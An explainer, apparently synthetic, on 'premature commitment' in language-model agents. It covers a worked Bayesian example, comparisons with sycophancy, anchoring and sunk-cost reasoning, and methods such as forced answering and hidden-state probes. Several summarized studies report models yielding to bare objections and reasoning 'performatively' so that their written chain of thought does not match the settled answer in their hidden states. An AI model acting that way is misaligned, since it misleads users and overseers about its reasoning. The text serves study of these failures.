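# Premature commitment in language-model agents: defending an early answer instead of revising it

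## What is premature commitment in a language-model agent?

Premature commitment is a failure of language-model agents, programs in which a language model uses tools to work through a task over many steps. The agent settles on an answer, or a reading of the evidence, before it has gathered or used evidence that should have changed the answer, and it spends the rest of its work supporting that choice. The result can be a tidy report with many citations and a wrong conclusion. The current use of the term comes from *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (Mehta and Datta, 2026), though researchers had described similar behaviour in chatbots about a year earlier.

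### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. On its own it cannot search the web or open a file. An agent adds a loop. The model writes some reasoning about what to do next, then names an action, such as a search query. A program carries out the action and appends the result, called the observation, to the text. The model continues from the longer text, and the loop repeats until the model gives an answer or the steps run out. Many agents follow the pattern of *ReAct* (2022), which alternates reasoning with action. In that design, a reasoning step does not affect the outside world, so it returns no observation. An agent can therefore reason at length about a document it has never opened, but it gets no new facts until it acts.

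A step is one round of reasoning, action and observation, and a run, or trajectory, is the whole record of one attempt at a task. The scaffold is the program around the model. It formats the prompts, routes the tool calls, adds each observation to the history and decides when the run is over (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026, *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*). The chain of thought is the reasoning text that the model writes before an answer. Researchers can read it, but it may not faithfully describe the computation that produced the answer.

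At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the sampling temperature controls how often the program picks less likely ones. At temperature zero it always picks the most likely token, so repeated runs of the same task are nearly identical. At 0.7, a common setting, two runs may differ in a single early word and then open different documents. At each layer and token position, the model also computes a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Llama-3.1-70B, the main model in Mehta and Datta's experiments, each hidden state has 8,192 numbers. Anyone can download that model and read its hidden states, which is one reason so much of the research uses open-weight models.

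### Settled, and settled too soon

An agent settles when it reaches an answer or plan that it keeps for the rest of the run. Every run that ends in an answer settles at some point, and settling early is often not a mistake. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, as it moved through a text grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. At the median, the model's preferred move stopped changing about halfway through its reasoning. Across all the points they checked, before and after settling, the preferred move was among the best available 76.7% of the time.

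*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) reports that a model can also settle early on a wrong answer. Both works define when a model settles by looking back from the end, because a preference that looks firm midway may still change.

Settling amounts to premature commitment when four conditions hold together:

1. The agent has settled on an answer or plan.
2. Relevant evidence was already in the run, or the agent could have obtained it cheaply.
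3. That evidence would have changed the answer of an impartial reasoner, someone who weighs the same material with no stake in the first answer.
4. The rest of the run goes into supporting the first answer.

Whether an agent has committed prematurely depends on the evidence available to it, not on whether its answer is true. If the neglected document was misleading, an agent could commit prematurely by ignoring it and still be right. A wrong answer is not premature commitment if nothing within the agent's reach pointed the other way. The condition about the impartial reasoner is the hardest to establish in practice, because someone has to know how strong the evidence was. None of the conditions requires a second party, whereas sycophancy is a shift towards what a user seems to want and stubbornness is a refusal to yield to someone else's good reasons.

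### A worked example

Suppose a water company asks an agent why complaints about brown tap water rose in May. The two candidate explanations are that pipe replacement in the north of the town stirred up sediment (A) and that a change at the treatment plant made the water more corrosive (B).

In step 1 the agent opens the complaints log and finds that complaints began to rise in the second week of May. In step 2 it opens the calendar of works, sees that the pipe replacement started that same week, and writes that the works are the likely cause, which is a sensible first guess. In step 3 it opens a map of the complaints and finds that most come from the south of the town, which gets its supply from different pipes. The agent can now revise its guess or defend it.

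| Step | A run that revises | A run that does not |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Notes that works in the north explain the southern complaints badly; looks for something that both districts share and finds the treatment plant | Writes that southern residents probably noticed the colour after hearing about the works; searches for "pipe replacement brown water" |
| 5 | Opens the plant's log and finds a change of chemical a few days before the complaints rose | Finds a general article explaining that pipe works can discolour water |
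| 6 | Checks a neighbouring town with the same plant and no pipe works; complaints rose there too | Opens the contractor's report and takes from it that crews flushed the new pipes |
| Answer | The change at the plant | The pipe works, with three citations |

Every statement in the right-hand column except the answer could be true. The article in step 5 is accurate, but it would exist whichever explanation was correct, so finding it should not have made the agent more confident in A. After step 3, the agent's searches could only find material like this.

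Bayes' rule shows how far the map should have moved it. Say that after step 2 the agent's belief in A is 0.7 and its belief in B is 0.3, odds of 7 to 3. A map with most complaints in the south is four times as likely if B is true as it is if A is true. The rule multiplies the odds by that ratio:

(0.7 / 0.3) × (1 / 4) = 7 / 12, or about 0.58

Odds of 7 to 12 correspond to a belief in A of 7/19, or about 0.37, and a belief in B of about 0.63. The agent should therefore favour B after step 3, even though it was right to favour A after step 2.

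If the excuse about southern residents hearing the news were certain to be true, the map would be about as likely under A as under B, so the ratio would be 1 and belief in A would stay at 0.7. But the factor of four already allows for the chance that something like this happened, so using the excuse again without checking it counts that chance twice.

An agent can also go wrong when weak evidence arrives piece by piece. Suppose that two independent documents replace the map, each only twice as likely under B as under A. After the first, the agent's belief in A should be 7/13, or about 0.54, so A is still more likely. After the second, it should be about 0.37, the same as with the map. If the agent dismisses each document because it does not overturn A alone, and then returns to 0.7, it will never change its answer, however many such documents it reads.

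### Stopping the search and explaining the results away

The run in the right-hand column looked at the contrary evidence and explained it away. A different run might have answered right after step 2 without opening the map. Both count as premature commitment if the map was easy to open, but they need different remedies, because telling an agent to search further doesn't help if it discounts whatever it finds.

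In *CAVEAT*, a study of shopping agents, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction. They built simulated online marketplaces in which exactly one product best met the user's request, and had the marketplace promote other products. In the largest version, with 2,112 products over 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6-Sol at high reasoning effort bought the best product in 90% of attempts without the promotion. With the promotion, the agent stopped on the first page with an acceptable but inferior product in all 50 attempts. Li and colleagues call this premature search closure.

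They reserve the term "premature commitment with unresolved evidence" for an agent that finds the right product and then rejects it over a fact it has misread, forgotten or misjudged, most often the price. They identified 23 such cases among the failures across their models, spanning 19 combinations of model, task and condition. In 13 of those combinations, another attempt succeeded by getting the decisive fact right, so the problem arose after the search. These cases show agents closing a question before the evidence supported it, but they don't show agents defending an earlier answer, since forgetting a price may be only a lapse.

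### When settling early is right

Decision theory has a classic argument for looking at evidence before deciding. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) recounts how Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson anticipated I. J. Good's 1967 proof that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. More evidence helps only if it might change the decision, so an agent that already has decisive evidence gains nothing from another document and may as well answer.

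Gathering more evidence also usually takes time and money. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) analyzes this trade-off with a puzzle about boxes. In the simplest version, a prize worth 1 is in one of two boxes. The agent can guess immediately or look in a box first, which reveals where the prize is but multiplies the reward by a discount γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Looking therefore yields γ for certain, while guessing has an expected reward of p, the probability the agent assigns to the more likely box. The agent should commit as soon as p exceeds γ. If p is 0.7, it should look when the discount is 0.9, but guess when the discount is 0.6 and accept a 30% chance of being wrong. Even if that early guess is wrong, the agent has not committed prematurely. For the water company, checking the map required only one step, which is minor compared with the cost of repairing the wrong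 thing.

Li and colleagues similarly consider it reasonable for a shopping agent to stop after a few acceptable options when the first results are an unbiased sample of what is on offer. Stopping early becomes a weakness when the marketplace controls the order of the results.

Agents also make the opposite error of searching too long. *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026) describes agents with high standards for sufficient evidence that keep collecting confirmation after the answer can be determined, until they run out of turns. Both errors appear in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), a study of whether agents stop in line with their own judgements of the evidence. When agents with a cue about their budget got twice as many actions, they answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and made about twice as many calls to a failing source, with no gain in success. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight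 model, answered too early when it was allowed to answer without evidence. On 55% of the questions whose source would have recovered after three failures, it answered before any real result arrived. A general instruction to search longer, or to stop sooner, would reduce one of these errors and worsen the other.

### Where the term comes from

Earlier research on chat described a similar problem. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and their co-authors (2025) split complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one turn at a time. Across 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to Gemini 2.5 Pro, average performance fell from 90% with the whole instruction at the start to 65% with the pieces. The models tended to fill the gaps with assumptions, offer a full solution too soon and then rely on it when later turns contradicted it. *Intent Mismatch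 Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) disputes part of this interpretation, arguing that making an early assumption and offering a tentative answer is not simply an error, and that the simulated users were passive and let wrong assumptions stand. The objection has some force, because a wrong guess does little harm when someone is there to correct it, but an agent working alone for thirty steps has nobody to correct it.

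Mehta and Datta extended the idea from conversations to agents. In an abstract of *When Agents Commit Too Soon* posted in June 2026, they wrote that agents settle on one reading of the evidence early and "then spend the rest of the run defending it", which they called premature commitment. Their experiments were narrower, measuring how similar the hidden states of repeated runs had become by a given step.

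In the body of the paper, Mehta and Datta stay closer to their data and describe what they measured as settling rather than failure. In their usage, settling is premature only if the agent had yet to find, or take into account, some evidence that would have sent it in another direction, and they say their experiments do not directly observe an agent rejecting such a correction. The paper that named the failure therefore does not demonstrate a case of it, and evidence that agents hold to an answer against contrary findings has to come from other work.

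### Why the usual checks miss it

The most common way to test an agent is to score its final answer. The score is available only after the run ends, and it does not distinguish an agent that never had the decisive document from one that read it and dismissed it. An agent that ignored contrary evidence also passes if its answer turns out to be right. Ríos-García and colleagues ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on scientific tasks and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the steps of each run. Agents obtained a result and then did not use it in 82% of runs on tasks that mainly required carrying out a known procedure, compared with 60% on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses. They generally scored higher on the procedural tasks even though more of those runs contained unused results, perhaps because an agent following a known procedure can neglect evidence and still reach the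 right answer.

For this reason some researchers grade the run itself. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (2025) introduced SeekBench, which breaks a search agent's record into reasoning, search, evidence and answer steps and checks, among other things, whether the agent answered when its evidence warranted an answer. *DoGBench* (2026), a later benchmark for agents that write documentation, reports SeekBench's finding that search agents trained with rewards (reinforcement learning) answered before they had sufficient evidence in 76.5% of runs. That figure counts early answers, some of which will have been correct.

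Another common check is to run the agent several times and trust the answer that most runs give. This works when the runs make independent mistakes. With two possible answers and eleven independent runs, each wrong 40% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 25% of the time. But the runs share a model and a prompt, and often the same first page of search results. If the calendar of works leads every run to name the pipes as the cause, the vote is only as reliable as a single run. Mehta and Datta warn that agreement can be high even when every run is wrong. A unanimous vote therefore doesn't show whether the runs found the right answer or all stopped at the same early guess.

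## How does it differ from sycophancy, stubbornness and sunk-cost reasoning?

Several older terms describe people or models that keep a wrong answer or drop a right one. Most of them differ from premature commitment in who supplied the answer, where the pressure to change it comes from, or whether the model revises too much or too little. In premature commitment, the agent reaches the answer itself and then revises it too little, given the evidence it found or could easily have found.

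| Term | Who supplied the answer | What pushes against it | How the model or person errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature commitment | The agent, early in its run | Evidence in the run or within easy reach | Settles too soon, then works to support the answer |
| Sycophancy | The user, by stating it, hinting at it or objecting to another | The model's own knowledge, or the evidence | Moves too far towards the user |
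| Stubbornness | The model | A person or another model with a good reason | Moves too little |
| Anchoring | A number or hint in the prompt | Everything else the model knows | Stays too close to the number or hint |
| Confirmation bias | Anyone | Contrary evidence | Looks for supporting evidence, or gives it too much weight |
| Overconfidence | Usually the model | Nothing, necessarily | Claims more certainty than its accuracy justifies |
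| Premature closure (medicine) | The clinician | Findings that the clinician has not yet checked | Accepts a diagnosis before verifying it |
| Escalation of commitment | Usually the decision-maker, who has already invested in it | Poor results | Invests more because of what is already spent |

The rows overlap, and one run can fit several of them.

### The neighbouring terms

Sycophancy and stubbornness are opposite errors in a disagreement with someone else. A model that keeps its answer is stubborn only if the objection is good. If the evidence for the answer is strong and the user writes only "are you sure?", the model should keep its answer.

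Anchoring is a bias towards a number or hint that the model happens to see before it decides. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024) tested 20 models for it by posing the same decision in two versions. In one example, a marketing manager decides what share of a budget, from 0% to 100%, to spend on promoting a new service. The second version first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 87%. That number is irrelevant to the right budget, so any shift in the answer between versions measures the anchoring effect.

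How strongly an anchor affects a model's answer can depend on what information the model already has. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, Bose (2026) measured this effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model repeated the anchor. The median was exactly 0 for general-knowledge questions and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, compared with about 0.49 for people. Bose notes that an anchor is the only information available about an invented quantity, so relying on it may be sensible.

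The first document a search agent reads can anchor its answer. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, so that they knew the right answer to every question. The first page of results held one document supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer and one neutral document. Putting the wrong document first instead of the right one made nine of ten models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by between 7.6 percentage points (GLM-5) and 66 points (MiniMax M2.5). When the models received all the evidence in the prompt instead of searching for it, order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten. Anchoring can give an agent its first answer, but the agent commits prematurely only if it then neglects evidence that should have changed that answer.

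Confirmation bias is a tendency to look for evidence that fits an existing belief, or to give such evidence too much weight. It can lead an agent to defend an early answer, but an agent can also do this without confirmation bias, for instance by never searching again. Belief entrenchment is a related pattern in which beliefs systematically move further in the direction they already leaned over many updates.

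Overconfidence is a mismatch between how sure a model is and how often it is right, and it can occur on a single question. An agent can commit prematurely while hedging every sentence, and an overconfident agent may still change its answer as soon as it reads a document that contradicts it. Giving the same answer every time is a poor sign of how firmly a model holds it. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that models could give the same answer in every sample and still abandon it after mild interference from the surrounding text.

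The most similar concept is premature closure, a medical term for accepting a diagnosis before verifying it, as when a doctor attributes chest pain to indigestion and does not order the test that would reveal a heart problem. Both involve settling on an answer too early, but premature closure also ends the inquiry. An agent that commits prematurely may keep searching for another twenty steps, collecting support for its answer the whole time.

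### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Suppose a user asks the water company's agent about the brown water and adds, "I think it's the pipe works, but please check." The agent searches and finds the map that points away from the pipe works, but still names them as the cause. This could be sycophancy or premature commitment. The obvious test is to repeat the task without the user's remark and see whether the agent makes the same mistake.

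Xiao and Yu ran such a test, adding a tentative wrong guess from the user to some questions and no guess to others. The guess lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Luna by 43.5 points and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by 42 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss. The agents went wrong at different stages:

- With the wrong guess, Luna's searches were 55.5 points less likely to return any document supporting the right answer. Part of the reason may be mechanical, because Luna tended to repeat the guessed name in its queries and the search tool matched words.
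- Qwen3-Next usually found such a document but became much less likely to open it.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM-5 opened these documents about as often as before and still gave more wrong answers.

Xiao and Yu conclude that the effect of a user's guess could reflect confirmation bias, trust in the user or sycophancy. Removing the guess shows whether it mattered, but not why. They also had agents state their own hypothesis before searching, which had smaller and less consistent effects. Those hypotheses differed from the users' guesses in content and were sometimes right, so the difference in effects can't be attributed only to who made the guess.

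In another run, the agent has searched the pipe contractor's records ten times without finding anything useful, and it searches them again. It is reasoning from sunk costs if it continues because of the effort already made, but it may have committed prematurely if it continues because it still believes the answer is there. One way to tell is to give a fresh agent the same findings without the record of the searches. If the fresh agent also turns to the contractor's records, past effort was probably not the reason the first agent continued. If it looks elsewhere, something in the record kept the first agent searching the contractor's records, though that could be an earlier conclusion rather than the effort.

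Finally, suppose the agent names the pipe works, the user replies "That's wrong", and the agent switches to the treatment plant. The new answer is correct, but the agent yielded to the objection alone, because the user offered no evidence. If the user had attached a map that the agent had not seen, switching would have been ordinary revision and refusing would have been stubborn. If the map was already in the run, the agent made two errors, first ignoring the evidence and then giving in to a bare objection.

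### Holding an answer alone and giving way to an objection

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), at Google DeepMind, Google Research and University College London, found tendencies related to both errors in a single model, even though the errors seem like opposites. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, they worked mainly with Gemma 3 12B, a small open-weight model. They asked it 2,000 two-option questions, such as which of two latitudes belongs to a given city.

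A second prompt then gave Gemma advice attributed to another language model, along with that adviser's stated accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The researchers invented the adviser and chose both its advice and its accuracy. The advice agreed with Gemma's first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out. In half of the conditions the prompt showed Gemma its first answer, and in the other half it replaced that answer with "xx". Gemma then gave a final answer.

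The researchers read Gemma's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two options, so they could measure its confidence in the first answer and then hide that answer from it. The same experiment is impossible with people, because they remember what they chose.

Averaged over all the advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the adviser disagreed, it changed in 85.0% of trials with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. When its answer was visible and the adviser's was blank, Gemma never changed. Seeing its own answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias.

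Gemma also gave opposing advice too much weight. Let p be its confidence in its first answer and q the adviser's accuracy. By Bayes' rule, its confidence after the adviser disagrees should be

p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.7, the result is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63. Gemma's confidence should fall by 0.17, and it should keep its answer. But when the first answer was hidden, its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under the rule. A fall of that size would take its confidence from 0.8 to about 0.37, and Gemma would switch answers. When the adviser agreed, the ratio was 1.095, close to the ideal of 1.

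The formula also implies that, with two options, a model should switch only when its confidence in its first answer is below the adviser's accuracy. Kumaran and colleagues measured the confidence above which Gemma switched less than half the time, again with its first answer hidden. It was 77%, 92% and 96% for advisers with accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70%. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss when there are two options, yet its disagreement usually changed Gemma's answer when Gemma was less than 77% confident.

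Gemma showed both tendencies when it could see its answer and the adviser disagreed. After the researchers subtracted the confidence boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still moved Gemma about twice as far as it should have. These two large errors partly cancelled, leaving its confidence only slightly too high.

The team ran further experiments to find out why a visible answer had this effect:

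- Copying did not explain it. On a task of picking the even number out of two, they replaced Gemma's correct first answer with the wrong one, and it changed that answer in 74.5% of trials. It changed its own correct answer in 8.8%.
- A preference for whatever is in the prompt over remembered facts did not explain it either. Gemma showed a similar bias about fictional cities whose latitudes were all listed in the prompt.
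- Ownership seemed to matter. When the prompt credited the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it in 33.2% of trials, compared with 31.3% when the answer was hidden.

GPT-4o and o1-preview also showed the choice-supportive bias. GPT-4o overweighted opposing advice too, but the researchers could not check this in o1-preview because they had no access to its probabilities. A small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all.

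Kumaran and colleagues argue that sycophancy alone cannot account for these results, because a sycophantic model would also give too much weight to agreement. But if sycophancy includes giving in to objections, the excessive weight on disagreement could be a form of it, and they suggest that training on human preferences may have made the models too deferential. Such deference would not explain why Gemma is more likely to keep its first answer when that answer is visible. They also found no confirmation bias when the first answer was hidden, since supportive advice received roughly the right weight. When the answer was visible, Gemma's confidence was already too close to the maximum to test for this bias.

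An agent working alone is in much the same position as Gemma with its answer visible, because each conclusion it writes remains in the history at every later step. A search may return a document that contradicts the conclusion, but no one tells the agent that it is wrong. When a user objects, the agent faces an explicit contradiction, the kind of input that Gemma overweighted. A model could therefore defend an answer for thirty steps and then abandon it after one sentence from the user. This is an extrapolation, because Kumaran and colleagues tested short exchanges about advice, with no tools or documents.

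It is also unclear whether ownership affects agents. Xiao and Yu described the same unproductive search work to some agents as their own and to others as a previous assistant's, and they detected no difference in how often any of ten models changed strategy. Their test used a list of searches, whereas Gemma was given a stated answer. The terms in the table therefore differ in who supplied the answer, but that may not predict how firmly an agent sticks to its course.

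### Do models defend the answers they are surest of?

A model that defends some answers and gives up others could be behaving sensibly, as long as it defends the ones it has most reason to trust. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, tested whether seven models do this. They obtained an answer, measured the model's confidence in it, and then checked whether the model kept the answer or deferred when challenged with a reply such as "Your answer to the initial question is incorrect".

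The "deference-consistency" score is +1 if a model's likelihood of keeping an answer always rises with its confidence in that answer, and −1 if it always falls. The score doesn't depend on how often the model gives way overall, so a model that yields to almost every challenge can still score +1 if it yields less often the more confident it is. The score therefore measures something separate from sycophancy and stubbornness, which concern whether a model changes its answers too much or too little.

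*Do Large Language Models Defend Their Beliefs Consistently?*, a related NeurIPS 2025 paper, defines "belief-consistent" behaviour similarly. How much a model should defer may depend on the task and the user, but on average it should not defer more often when its confidence is high than when it is low.

Most models in the study by Pal and colleagues were moderately consistent. Averaged over four sets of questions (code, short factual questions, difficult science, and mathematics), GPT-4o mini scored 0.879, GPT-4o 0.836, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.563 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.436. On the science questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −0.168, so if anything it was slightly more likely to abandon the answers it was more confident in.

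These scores are based on the probabilities that the models assigned to their answers. For the three open-weight models, Pal and colleagues also measured confidence by sampling each answer several times, and this could reverse the result. On the short factual questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.636 by sampling and −0.891 by its probabilities. Whether a model appears to defend the right answers therefore depends on how its confidence is measured, and Pal and colleagues say there is no consensus on the best method.

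All seven models kept correct answers more often than incorrect ones. But the experiment tested how models respond to objections that contain no evidence, so a high score does not mean that a model would give up a confident answer after reading a document that refutes it.

### Escalation of commitment

Sunk-cost reasoning means continuing with something because of money, time or effort already spent. Escalation of commitment is the broader pattern of putting more into a failing course of action, which may also come from a wish to justify the original decision. The psychologist Barry Staw demonstrated it in 1976 with a simulated investment, in which people put the most money into a failing company division when they had chosen that division themselves.

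Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, adapted Staw's experiment for OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini in four studies with 6,500 trials in total. In the first study, o4-mini played a financial executive and chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million for research. The researchers then told it how the divisions had performed over five years and that its job depended on sound judgement, and asked it to divide another $20 million between the two. In a comparison condition, a predecessor had made the first choice.

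After poor results, o4-mini gave an average of 4.65 million of the 20 million dollars to a division it had chosen, and 5.18 million to one a predecessor had chosen. Being responsible for the failing choice led the model to give slightly less, the opposite of Staw's finding with people. After good results, a division it had chosen received 14.41 million.

In the second study, o4-mini advised a vice-president who had made the first investment. After poor results, the model never endorsed a plan to put more money into the same division in 500 trials. It endorsed a plan to move the money to the other division in only 12.6% of trials, so it may have been reluctant to approve any plan.

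Bose also found no sunk-cost effect, this time in gpt-oss-120B. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the model's rate of continuing by less than two percentage points in all twelve conditions, compared with about 35 points for people. The result held when Bose replaced the familiar business scenario with invented projects and when nothing in the prompt indicated a test of sunk costs. But the prompts stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it would cost less, which made the right choice fairly plain. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports an experiment on when people and models give up a goal that is no longer worthwhile. Most models differed from the human averages.

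Barkett and colleagues got very different results in their other two studies. In the third study, two copies of o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing investment before deciding. The reported escalation rate was 99.2% when the two were peers who decided jointly, and 46.2% when one decided and the other only advised.

The difference is large, but the paper does not define what counted as escalation in this study. Its figures for the average share given to one division are also inconsistent. It lists 0.462 for the hierarchical pairs and 0.992 for the peers, the same numbers as the escalation rates. The groups were nearly equal in size, so the overall average should be about 0.73, but the paper gives 0.487. These problems make the 99.2% escalation rate among peers weak evidence that discussion between peers causes escalation. Whether it does is a separate question from whether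 an agent conforms to a majority of other agents.

In the fourth study, o4-mini played a finance executive who had championed one division for more than twenty years. That division was declining while its rival grew. The executive's stock options depended on the declining division, and the executive also faced a divorce, a child's college fees, and the loss of their job and reputation. When asked to divide $50 million, o4-mini gave the declining division 68.95% on average, and at least 60% in more than 97% of trials.

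This condition may measure how well the model plays a role. The prompt describes someone with strong personal reasons to protect the division, and the model may have written what such a person would do. Given those stock options, the decision may even serve the character's interests, in which case past spending need not have influenced it. The model also made no first choice of its own in this study, so it had no earlier decision to defend.

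In Bose's test of whether gpt-oss-120B returns favours, the model agreed to a burdensome request every time when one sentence described it as warm and cooperative, and refused almost every time when the sentence described it as skeptical and independent. Whether the other party had done it a favour made no difference under either description. Bose concludes that such an experiment measures the persona. To rule out this explanation for their own result, Barkett and colleagues would have needed a condition with the same executive and the same failing division but none of the personal stakes. Even if the role causes the behaviour, it could still matter to a company that gives an agent such a role.

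The closest evidence about search agents comes from Xiao and Yu, who gave models a record of ten searches along a path that did not lead to the answer. Other runs began with a record of about the same length that contained only neutral documents. Qwen3-Next moved to a productive line of search in 100% of runs with no record, 87% with the neutral record and 23.5% with the dead-end record. Seven other models did so less often with the dead-end record than with the neutral one, by 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points, and MiniMax M2.5 showed no difference.

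The investment tasks stated that the current course had poor prospects, but in these searches the agents had to notice that themselves. Their persistence may not be sunk-cost reasoning, however. A language model continues the text it is given, so ten searches along one path may lead it to write an eleventh of the same kind, regardless of how much effort the first ten took.

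## How can researchers tell that a model has settled before it says so?

A model may settle on an answer some time before writing it down, so the text of a run doesn't show when it settled. Researchers have two main ways to estimate this. They can cut the reasoning off at several points and make the model answer immediately, or train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict its final answer from its hidden states. Neither method shows whether the model settled too soon.

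### Cutting the reasoning short

Forced answering works on a finished piece of reasoning, usually about a question with a fixed set of possible answers:

1. The researcher saves the model's whole chain of thought and its final answer.
2. The researcher chooses checkpoints, such as every tenth of the reasoning or the end of every sentence.
3. At each checkpoint, the researcher deletes the rest of the reasoning, inserts the marker that normally ends it, and adds a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
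4. The model gives each possible answer a score, and the researcher converts the scores into probabilities. The most likely answer is the forced answer.

If the options are A to D and z is the score of each, the probability of A is

e^(z_A) / (e^(z_A) + e^(z_B) + e^(z_C) + e^(z_D))

Because the four probabilities always add up to 1, the method produces a favourite at every checkpoint, even where the model would have written that it did not know yet.

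A confidence trajectory is the probability of one reference answer, usually the model's final answer, at successive checkpoints. The commitment point is the earliest checkpoint after which the forced answer no longer changes.

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* points out that a model left to continue from each checkpoint at temperature zero would only reproduce its original text. It would reach the same conclusion every time, so this seemingly simpler test would make it appear to have settled before writing a word.

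Take the water company again, with the pipe works (A) and the treatment plant (B) as the possible causes. Suppose the model finally answers B, and the researcher forces an answer at eleven checkpoints:

| Reasoning kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
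| Forced answer | A | A | B | B | A | B | B | B | B | B | B |

The easiest way to find the commitment point is to work backwards from the end. The forced answer is B at every checkpoint from 100% down to 50%, and A at 40%, so the commitment point is 50%, and the last change happened somewhere between 40% and 50%. The forced answer is also B at 20% and 30%, but it returns to A at 40%.

At 50%, the model in the table gives B a probability of only 0.58, so a model can pass its commitment point without being confident. For this reason, some researchers also require a minimum confidence. With a minimum of 0.88, this model would count as settled at 70%.

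### Reading the answer from hidden states

To build a probe, researchers collect hidden states from many finished pieces of reasoning and label each with the answer the model eventually gave. They train the probe to predict the label from the hidden states, then test it on questions it has not seen. Because the labels are the model's own answers, an accurate probe predicts the answer the model will give, even when that answer is wrong.

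In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) first tried a linear probe, the simplest kind, which multiplies each number in a single hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the results. It did little better than chance, probably because the hidden state at any one word often contains no information about the answer. They then used an attention probe, which combines the hidden states of all the words so far and learns which to weight most heavily. They trained it on reasoning cut off at random lengths so that it would work at any point in the reasoning.

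Using a trained probe takes less computation than forced answering, which adds some at every checkpoint. A probe also works within a single run, whereas Mehta and Datta's method compares hidden states across repeated runs.

### Easy questions and hard questions

Boppana and colleagues studied two large open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b, on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall, while GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions. At each point in the reasoning, they compared the probe and the forced answer with a third method, in which another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer it indicated, or replied "N/A" if it did not yet indicate one.

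On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start of the reasoning, while Gemini reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. The researchers measured the gap between the rates at which the probe's and Gemini's accuracy rose, where 0 means that the rates were equal. For DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on the hard questions, the final answer could be predicted from that model's hidden states earlier than from its text.

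A question that is easy for one model may be hard for another. On MMLU-Redux, the probe was generally less accurate at the start of the reasoning in smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. In the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved mostly in the second half of the reasoning.

Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when the model is already confident but continues to write as if it were undecided. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 answered a multiple-choice question about the meaning of "New World Order". The probe gave one option a probability above 90% before the reasoning began, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

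The word "performative" may overstate what the measurements show. A model that can answer from the question alone will look settled at the start, and it may write out its reasoning only because its training rewarded long reasoning. Gemini was also instructed to reply "N/A" until the text pointed to an answer, which explains some of its delay.

However, some expressions of doubt in the text did appear to reflect the model's uncertainty. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 responses, the probe's confidence was at least 90% from start to finish. Reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracking were less than half as frequent in these responses as in the others (0.020 per step, compared with 0.045). But these remarks did not consistently come before or after shifts in the probe's output. On MMLU-Redux, DeepSeek-R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift, while gpt-oss-120b's tended to come first.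 The results also changed with the size of the time window.

### One pivotal sentence

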